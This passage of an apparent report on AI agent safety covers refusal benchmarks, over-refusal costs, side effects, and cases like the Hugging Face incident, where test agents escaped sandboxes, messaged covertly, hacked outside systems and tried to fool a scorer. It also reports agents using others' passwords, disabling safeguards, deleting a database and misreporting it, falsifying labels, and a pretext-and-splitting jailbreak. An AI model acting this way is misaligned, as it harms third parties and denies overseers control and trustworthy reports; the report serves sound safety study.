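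A request to post many reviews can also be honest or deceptive. A travel writer might ask an agent to post forty overdue reviews of hotels she stayed in, all from her own account. The café owner's twenty reviews deceive readers because no customer wrote them. An agent can notice some signs of deception, such as having to open a new account for each review and make up the text. But if the owner says that twenty real customers dictated their reviews, the agent can't check, so it has to take the owner's word or refuse. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

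Agents also tend not to reconsider a task once they have started it. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* introduced OS-Blind, a benchmark of 300 tasks in which the instruction is harmless and the harm comes only from what the agent finds or from the result. Most of the agents caused the harm in more than 90% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73.0% of tasks working alone and 92.7% as part of a multi-agent system. One likely reason for the increase is that each agent in such a system sees only part of the job.

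The users in OS-Blind make innocent requests, so the benchmark doesn't measure misuse directly. But a user with bad intentions can word a request just as innocently, and a safeguard that examines only the opening instruction would miss the harm in both cases.

### How often agents refuse

Early results varied widely. OpenAI reported in January 2025 that in an internal test, Operator refused 97% of harmful agentic tasks, such as buying illicit items. Some of the harmful requests came partway through a conversation.

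Academic researchers found much lower rates with other models. *OS-Harm*, a benchmark from the same year, has 150 tasks involving programs such as an email client, a code editor and a browser. Its misuse tasks cover harassment, disinformation and similar harms. According to a summary of *OS-Harm*, agents behaved unsafely in 48% of misuse tasks with GPT-4.1, 52% with o4-mini, 64% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 70% with both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These percentages are approximate because an AI judge decided which runs were unsafe, and its F1 score against human judgements was 0.76 (a score of 1 means no missed violations and no false alarms). The models are also old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

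Anthropic has published more recent figures from two tests. Its computer-use test gives the model a sandbox with a graphical interface and a command line, and 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse. The other test gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 legitimate ones that may look suspicious, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each coding request ten times. It ran both tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products.

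| Model | Harmful computer-use tasks refused | Malicious coding requests refused | Legitimate coding requests helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85.7% | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.8% | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse 16 of the 112 computer-use tasks. It may not have completed all 16, because the test measures only refusal. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about six points either way, so most of the differences in the first column could be due to chance.

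Opus 5 has the highest refusal rate for computer use and the lowest for coding. The two tests cover different harms, which may explain the reversal. Either way, a company can't assume a model that refuses to write malware will also refuse to track someone's movements.

Newer models don't always refuse harmful requests more often. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic compared. It also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations.

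OpenAI bases its agentic tests of GPT-6 Astra on difficult examples from real use, including chats in which the model can act through connected services. The tests cover the model's actions as well as its final reply. A test of the reply alone might count an agent as safe even if it sent a threatening message and then apologised for it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including requests for help with fraud or with planning a violent attack. Because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, the tests cannot show how often Astra goes wrong in ordinary use.

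A user can also reword a refused request. OpenAI tests for this with adaptive attackers that get repeated attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, but the test measures harmful assistance in general, not computer use specifically.

### An espionage campaign and what stopped it

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions.

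Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators got around this by telling Claude that it worked for a security firm and was running defensive tests. They also split the operation into small requests that each looked routine. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations.

The account comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind it. The agent also worked mostly through command-line tools, so the case is only indirect evidence about agents that click through websites. But the same method of giving a false explanation and making a series of small requests would work just as well for collecting profiles or opening accounts. Refusal training didn't prevent the misuse in this case, and account monitoring caught it only after some of the break-ins.

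Developers therefore add safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement of a single request. OpenAI blocked Operator from visiting some websites and planned to use software and human reviewers to look for abuse after the launch. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI can combine warning signs from several conversations, although it describes testing this on self-harm and violence, not on fraud. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Such a system would make a user's fortieth request for a new email account look unusual, even if each request looked ordinary on its own.

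A provider can only connect the requests it receives, so a user who splits a job among several providers, or among accounts that appear unrelated, leaves each provider with an incomplete record. A user who runs an open model on their own hardware avoids account monitoring entirely. The model may still refuse harmful requests, but the user can train it not to.

### The cost to legitimate users

Operator refused many harmless requests as well as harmful ones. On OpenAI's test of harmless requests that might look harmful, it refused 45%, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had deliberately made Operator cautious for its first release.

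Later models show the same tension. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refused legitimate ones more often. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that look for dangerous uses of biology and hacking, and acknowledged that false alarms would frustrate some users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the system passed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index, mostly science questions, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI, another testing company, measured a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

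A handover does less harm than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's.

Even a small rate of false refusals can affect many people, because legitimate users greatly outnumber malicious ones. Let $q$ be the share of sensitive requests that are malicious, $r$ the share of malicious requests that the model refuses, and $f$ the share of legitimate ones that it fails to help with. The share of all refusals that fall on legitimate users is then

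$$\frac{(1-q)f}{(1-q)f + qr}.$$

Suppose that 1% of sensitive coding requests are malicious. With Mythos 5.1's results from the table ($r = 0.903$ and $f = 0.016$), about 64% of the requests it refused would be legitimate, compared with about 26% for Opus 5. Out of 10,000 such requests, Mythos 5.1 would stop about 7 more malicious ones than Opus 5 and turn away about 129 more legitimate ones. The 1% is only an assumption, but a developer has to weigh the harm prevented against the inconvenience to legitimate users. Stopping one attack on a hospital would probably justify that inconvenience, but stopping seven spam campaigns might not.

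Developers can ease the trade-off by finding out who the user is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields. This helps a security team that tests its own network, but not a recruiter whose agent refuses to collect public profiles, because no comparable programme exists for ordinary office work.

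## Unintended damage and actions beyond what the user authorised

An agent can also do harm when the user's request is harmless and nobody has planted instructions in what the agent reads. Suppose a developer asks an agent to publish a program on a public code-sharing site. The agent uploads the whole project folder, which also contains the secret key to the company's cloud account. The leak is a side effect, a harmful change that an agent causes while carrying out a harmless request.

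Suppose an office manager asks an agent to correct a supplier's address, but the manager's account doesn't have permission to edit that record in the company's database. The agent finds an administrator's password in a settings file, logs in with it and makes the correction. The new address is right and the agent has damaged nothing, but it has exceeded its authority, because neither the manager nor the company had allowed it to use that password.

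A checker can find many side effects by comparing the computer before and after the task. It may miss that the agent used someone else's password to correct a record, because the corrected record looks the same whoever edited it. To detect this, the checker has to examine the steps the agent took, and the checker's developer has to know what the agent was allowed to do.

### When the instructions are silent

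Instructions rarely cover everything. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space has allowed it to delete something, but hasn't said what. Emptying the recycle bin is probably fine, but the agent shouldn't delete the only copy of the family photographs, even though that would free up more space.

Whether an agent may use a saved password is harder to judge. If a user asks for last month's invoices from a supplier's website and the browser has saved the user's login, using it seems to be part of the request. But if the saved login belongs to a colleague who once borrowed the laptop, the user can't give permission to use it.

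When OpenAI reviews its agents' work, it counts an action as severe if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object. This test works for the photographs, but less well when an agent gets past a block, because the user may be delighted and only the employer would object.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to make emergency changes to some software and deploy them directly, before anyone had reviewed them. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version of the code. Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception and then tried to deploy. The user had asked for the direct deployment, so whether Astra exceeded its authority depends on whether the user was entitled to waive the safeguard. OpenAI counted the case as severe.

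An agent has to consider whether the user would object to an action and whether the user has the right to approve it. If either answer is unclear and the action is hard to undo, the agent should ask.

### Side effects in ordinary tasks

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, measured side effects on requests that were clear, harmless and achievable. They took 40 tasks from the first OSWorld that their agent could already complete, and built 45 versions that kept the same instructions but added a hazard to the computer, such as an extra file, a decoy or a protected setting. Each version had a safe way to finish and an unsafe shortcut, which was often easier. The checker kept the original test of success and added tests for damage, such as changes to files or permissions outside the task.

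The agent completed all 45 tasks, which would have earned it a perfect score from the original checkers, but it completed only 28 of them (62.2%) safely. The other 37.8% shows how much damage a test of completion alone can miss. It is not an estimate of everyday risk, because every task contained a trap.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then added a guardrail, a second model that judges each action before the harness carries it out. With the best guardrail, unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, while safe completions stayed at 28. On balance, the guardrail stopped the agent in two tasks but did not help it complete any more tasks safely. A difference of two tasks could be due to chance.

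The same guardrail did better when it judged single actions. People labelled 324 actions as allowed (80), unrelated to the task but harmless (116), or unsafe (128), and the guardrail matched 79.9% of the labels. It performed substantially worse on actions from the tasks with added hazards. One likely reason is that 88 of the 128 unsafe actions came from a model assigned to propose unsafe actions, and only 21 came from an agent working on a hazard task. It's easier to recognise a dangerous action that has nothing to do with the request than a slightly too broad version of the right one. The guardrail also received only the instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, so it could not account for a warning the agent had read ten steps earlier.

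*OSWORLD 2.0* also reports on safety separately from its main score, so its completion rates are not rates of safe completion.

### Carrying on despite warning signs

The instructions in *OSGuard* are always sound, but BLIND-ACT, a 2025 benchmark by Shayegani and colleagues, covers ones that are not. According to Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, it tests for agents that ignore the context of an instruction or continue when the goal is ambiguous, impossible or contradictory. For example, a careful assistant who was asked to close an old account would stop on learning that this would also delete seven years of invoices.

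OpenAI has a related test of how agents respond to barriers such as "access denied" errors and content restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%, both at their highest reasoning setting. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the models ran without safeguards that would probably have stopped many of these attempts. OpenAI built the test after it had finished training Astra, so the improvement doesn't come from training on the test cases.

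### OpenAI's computer-use safety benchmark

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it compared its own models with Anthropic's on computer-use tasks with a risk of unintended consequences. Astra caused a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 11.5%, Claude Fable 5 in 18.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0%. With Auto-review, in which another model checks risky actions, the rate fell to 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol.

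OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke failure, so Sol's harm rate of about one in five does not apply to ordinary tasks. The comparison between models is more informative, but OpenAI designed the test and ran it on both its own models and its rivals'. It gave every model the same simple harness and left out its own extra protections, which makes the comparison fairer, although the developers' safeguards and computer tools still differed. The benchmark also reflects OpenAI's view of when an agent should hold back, which Astra was trained on. Anthropic might judge unclear cases differently. The gap between Astra and the Claude models is large, but an independent test would be better evidence.

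The system card breaks down the results of what appear to be the same kind of tests, run in OpenAI's own setup. The tasks use workplace software such as email, messaging and sales programs, and include ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task can be completed safely. The table gives the share of cases with each outcome. The confirmation policy is a set of instructions on when the model must get the user's approval, for example before certain purchases.

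| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

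Some rates are higher than the overall rate, presumably because only some tasks give the agent a chance to spend money.

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths, so Sol could usually follow the rule once given one. The policy helped Astra much less, perhaps because Astra had already learned most of it in training. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks. A rule about asking is less useful for preventing leaks, because an agent that doesn't identify a document as confidential won't recognise that it needs to ask.

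### Longer work and real use

A remote worker's permissions change from one job to the next, often without notice. OpenAI tested how its dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and have their own cloud computers, handle such changes. Each test had a first task, several related tasks and a final one, and the agent had to work out from records and earlier decisions what it was allowed to do in each. When there were five tasks between the first and the last, the agent committed moderate violations in 8.6% of samples, such as carrying information into an unrelated task or editing a shared document. With ten tasks in between, the rate rose to 19.7%. OpenAI saw no severe violations, and in a separate test the agent adapted correctly in all 17 cases in which someone explicitly changed its permissions. But even the longer tests had only twelve tasks, far fewer than an employee handles in a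 month, and they don't show whether the rate would keep rising.

To estimate how often agents overstep in real work, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex and had its models redo the last part of each. Another model simulated the computer's responses. An automated monitor flagged severe behaviour by Astra in 34 tasks and by Sol in 73. At Astra's rate of about one in 1,600, a company running 10,000 such tasks a week could expect about six severe cases.

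In one of these cases, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, the user wanted fake users added to a workspace for testing. The normal route rejected the request, so Astra used an administrative connection to write them directly into the database. Astra also searched for login details more often than Sol, although it received fewer flags overall.

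Anthropic reports similar overreach by Claude Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. That rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's, because one task can involve hundreds of completions.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no more changes without permission. Lemkin reported on social media that the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also told him that the data could not be restored, but a rollback recovered it. If Lemkin had believed this false statement and started again, it could have done as much harm as the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

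### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of agents exceeding their authority occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

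Many of the tasks may have been impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from that group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report describe what followed:

1. On July 8, agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages.
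2. They used a flaw in the same service to reach the internet.
3. On July 10, one agent found 14 sets of login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Users had exposed them in public by mistake. The agent shared them with the others.
4. From July 11 to 13, agents used these details and previously unknown flaws to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems. They took further passwords and downloaded four private code repositories.
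5. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a group of research computers. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the cause.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident on OpenAI's premises. Two of them work at METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

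The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without solving the task. They had already worked out how to produce flags that way, and most were trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a flag was obtained.

The agents understood what they were allowed to do. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." A few refused to take part, and one talked another out of emailing a dataset's owner for access. But ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, and Wijk and colleagues found no attempt to alert a human. These findings are preliminary because the investigators had six days on site and relied on AI models to read most of the transcripts.

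People had missed earlier signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop. After agents caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI repaired the service and, on July 7, resumed the tests.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff used an open model instead.

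OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, made its sandboxes more isolated, and shut down the research model. It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI is also training its models to ask for help or stop when a task turns out to be broken.

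An office agent's user doesn't ask it to hack anything, the developer's safeguards are on, and the agent usually has far less time to think. OpenAI later found that its normal harness and instructions made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. But the behaviour had also appeared in training tasks that resembled office work. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access, so it tried to break into the package service to get online.

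Agents are also getting better at bypassing blocks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. The rating means employers can rely less on technical barriers alone to keep such an agent within its authority.

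### Testing whether it would happen again

OpenAI then built a test from the hardest ExploitGym problems. It planted a second flag as bait, known as a honeypot, in a nearby system that was outside the assignment and took real effort to break into. A well-behaved agent should leave that flag alone, however often it fails at the actual problem.

According to the launch announcement, Sol attacked the bait in 48.2% of cases and Astra in none. Two days earlier, *Path to Astra* had put Sol's rate at 56%. The system card gives 55.4%, and 59.6% on a slightly updated version of the test. The launch announcement doesn't explain its lower figure, which may come from a different run or version. In all of these results, Sol attacked the bait about half the time or more and Astra never did.

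OpenAI writes in the system card that the zero result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real settings. It notes that the test has only two planted systems and unusually hard hacking problems, and that the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

Another test in the same system card supports that caution. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs it invented identities and tried to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated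 reply. It also often suspected it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in a real setting.

The AI news site Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, as saying that the near-zero scores suggest "whack-a-mole", in which a developer removes particular bad behaviours without removing their cause. OpenAI replies in its system card that it penalised cheating in general but did not build training tasks to match the honeypot test. The Institute's results somewhat support Greenblatt's view, since a model that had never touched the bait still attacked outsiders in 12% of runs when nobody had told it not to.

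### Claude outside the sandbox

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

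Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a fifth case, in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access for a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model went beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

Anthropic's newest test is more relevant to ordinary work because it uses routine tasks. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) put Claude in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness and placed something outside that would help it finish the task. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but once outside they misbehaved far less often than earlier models.

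Anthropic reported on releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 that the model was less prone to escape sandboxes in controlled tests, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). This may partly be a reaction to being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, the model's internal states linked a suspicion of being tested to a choice it made.

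### Why agents overstep

Some failures come from poor understanding. The four Claude incidents began with a false statement about the internet connection, and an agent that uploads a secret key may not have recognised it. Sol's unauthorised transactions fell sharply once it had a written policy. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, could reduce how often it reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. But poor understanding can't explain why agents attacked Hugging Face after writing that they had no permission to do so.

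OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to over-eagerness and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. The Hugging Face incident fits this explanation well, because the agents that misbehaved were mostly stuck on tasks they couldn't solve, and those allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. Anthropic likewise reports that Mythos 5.1's rare overreach was aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any goal of its own.

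Over-eagerness may come from training that rewarded agents without regard to whether they stayed within bounds. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post on a test copy of a social media site and set its "updated" time to a particular value. The site had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward.

Such a task is especially harmful when training compares attempts, because a rare success is weighted heavily. If one of eight equally long attempts breaks out and succeeds while the other seven stay within bounds and fail, the first gets an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125, even one that stopped and reported the problem. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove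 that the faulty rewards caused the increase.

An agent may also have a goal that conflicts with the user's. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident risked failing their own tasks to help the group, although their goal was mostly for the group to succeed at cheating on the same test. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a clearer example in a simulated study of the welfare of AI models. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. This suggests that concern for the models' welfare, rather than a misunderstanding of the task, had motivated the false labels.

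These explanations can all be true of the same agent, but they need different remedies. A clearer policy helps an agent that doesn't know the rule, while an agent that knows the rule and breaks it needs different training or tighter limits.

Several experiments could help separate misunderstanding from over-eagerness. Researchers could ask a fresh copy of the model whether an action is allowed, then see whether the agent takes it anyway. This tests understanding better than adding the rule to the instructions, since a reminder may also change the behaviour of an agent that already knew the rule. To measure over-eagerness, they could compare solvable and impossible versions of the same task, with and without an accepted way to give up.

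To test the role of rewards, researchers could train two models in runs that differ only in whether crossing a boundary can earn a reward, then test both on boundaries that neither has met. To look for a conflicting goal, they could offer an agent access that wouldn't help with its task. An agent that was only over-eager to finish the task would have no reason to take it.

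## Permissions, human approval and monitoring

Agents overstep for several reasons, and a company that uses them needs protections that work whatever the reason. It can limit what an agent can access, require it to get a person's approval before certain actions, or monitor it and stop it when something goes wrong.

An access limit rules an action out completely. An agent with no login for the payroll system can't change a salary, whether it has misread a request or is obeying a planted instruction. But a limit can't prevent misuse of access that the agent needs for its work, so an agent that has to send emails can still send the wrong one. Human approval can prevent some of this misuse, because a reviewer can reject one email and allow the next, but the reviewer has to notice the problem. Monitoring can reveal a pattern across many actions that each look harmless, though often only after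 some of them have taken effect.

People who work with agents already combine these methods. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it in real time and review the results afterwards.

### One purchase

Suppose an employee asks an agent to buy an office chair for under $250 from one of her company's usual suppliers. The protections might work like this:

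1. The agent's browser opens only the suppliers' websites, and the agent pays with a card that has a $250 limit.
2. Before the agent places the order, the harness shows the employee the chair and the total price, and she approves the purchase.
3. A second model compares the order with her request and looks for signs of trouble, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account.
4. The harness records every action and who approved the order.
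5. She can stop the agent at any point, and she can cancel the order or return the chair.

The card limit would block a $900 chair but not a $240 chair of the wrong kind. The employee would probably notice the wrong chair on the confirmation screen, but if the screen shows only the item and the price, she won't notice that the order is going to the company's old office. The second model could miss this too, because it may have no information about the move. The company can use the log afterwards to work out where the address came from, but the log doesn't prevent the mistake by itself. The employee can cancel the order only until the supplier ships it, and a return takes time and may cost money.

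The harness has to enforce confirmation, because a model may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own limits. When OpenAI simulated its staff's coding tasks, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up a helper that would run every hour and fix failing tests. Astra let the helper take every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions.

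A log is more reliable if it records what the software did instead of the agent's description of it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, an experimental computer-use agent. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

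### From Operator's questions to automated review

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was meant to ask for the user's approval before it completed a purchase, sent an email or took similar actions. On a test of 607 tasks, it asked 92% of the time when it should have. OpenAI had also tried the model without protections on 100 everyday requests. It made 13 mistakes, five of which were hard to reverse or possibly serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

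OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time, so the estimate would hold only if users caught nearly every mistake they were shown. A user could easily approve the medication reminder without checking the date.

On sensitive websites such as email, Operator also had a "watch mode", which paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. Users had to stay present, though not necessarily attentive, which removed much of the reason for delegating the work. Eight of the twelve people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to do something else while the agent worked.

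Later products ask for approval less often. GitHub's Copilot, which gained computer use in October 2026, asks before it controls an application. GitHub says users can choose to always allow an application and can later review or reset that choice. But permission to control a web browser is much broader than permission to make a single purchase.

OpenAI introduced Auto-review for its Codex software in April 2026. Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, and a second model reviews any action it tries to take outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions taken inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Without the reviewer, the user would have been asked to approve each of the other 720. The reviewer allowed 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found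 a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Sandboxing also reduces how often an agent asks for permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%.

The reviewer sees a shortened record of the conversation, the relevant tool results and the proposed action, but not the agent's private reasoning. Codex stops after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. OpenAI's user guide *Auto-review* adds that the user must still grant permission to control a desktop application.

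On OpenAI's computer-use safety benchmark, Auto-review cut bad outcomes by four fifths for GPT-5.6 Sol (from 22.0% to 4.3%) but by only a quarter for GPT-6 Astra (from 2.4% to 1.8%). Astra's remaining mistakes may be ones the reviewer also has difficulty recognising. Astra without a reviewer had fewer bad outcomes than Sol with one, so the choice of model mattered more than the review on these tasks.

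In a separate test with artificial examples of over-eager behaviour, the reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions it should have denied. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. It judges only requests to leave the sandbox, so an agent can overwrite the only copy of a report in a folder it is allowed to edit without triggering a review.

A denial also has to stay in force when an agent tries to get around it. When OpenAI tested how its models react to a denial, Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, while Astra never tried.

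### Does human approval make an agent safe?

The case for relying on human approval goes roughly like this:

1. The agent asks before every action that could do serious harm.
2. The person understands what the action will do.
3. The person pays attention every time.
4. So the person stops the harmful actions.

Operator's 92% is a good rate for a single action, but some tasks involve many. If a task had ten actions that needed confirmation, and Operator had an independent 92% chance of asking about each, it would ask about all ten only 43% of the time ($0.92^{10} \approx 0.43$).

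The first premise has a deeper problem, because harm can come from a series of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

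Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions and gave each person 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
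| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Adding information cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%, but people took more than twice as long to decide. With the last version, they still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and its advantage over the full log may be due to chance. Participants in all four groups also had more reason to be suspicious than an office worker would, since half of the requests were unsafe.

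Prompts in real products can be less informative than any of these. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effects. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

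People also misjudge finished work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. That experiment had only 12 participants, but *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a larger study of coding agents, found a similar problem. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected the output but often missed hidden defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found the defects much more often on some tasks than on others.

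Reviewers' attention seems to decline with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. Habituation is the likelier explanation, according to the study, because reviewers who had simply learned that the code was good should have kept examining it just as closely. Deadlines can also reduce attention. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something".

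In Yan's study, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

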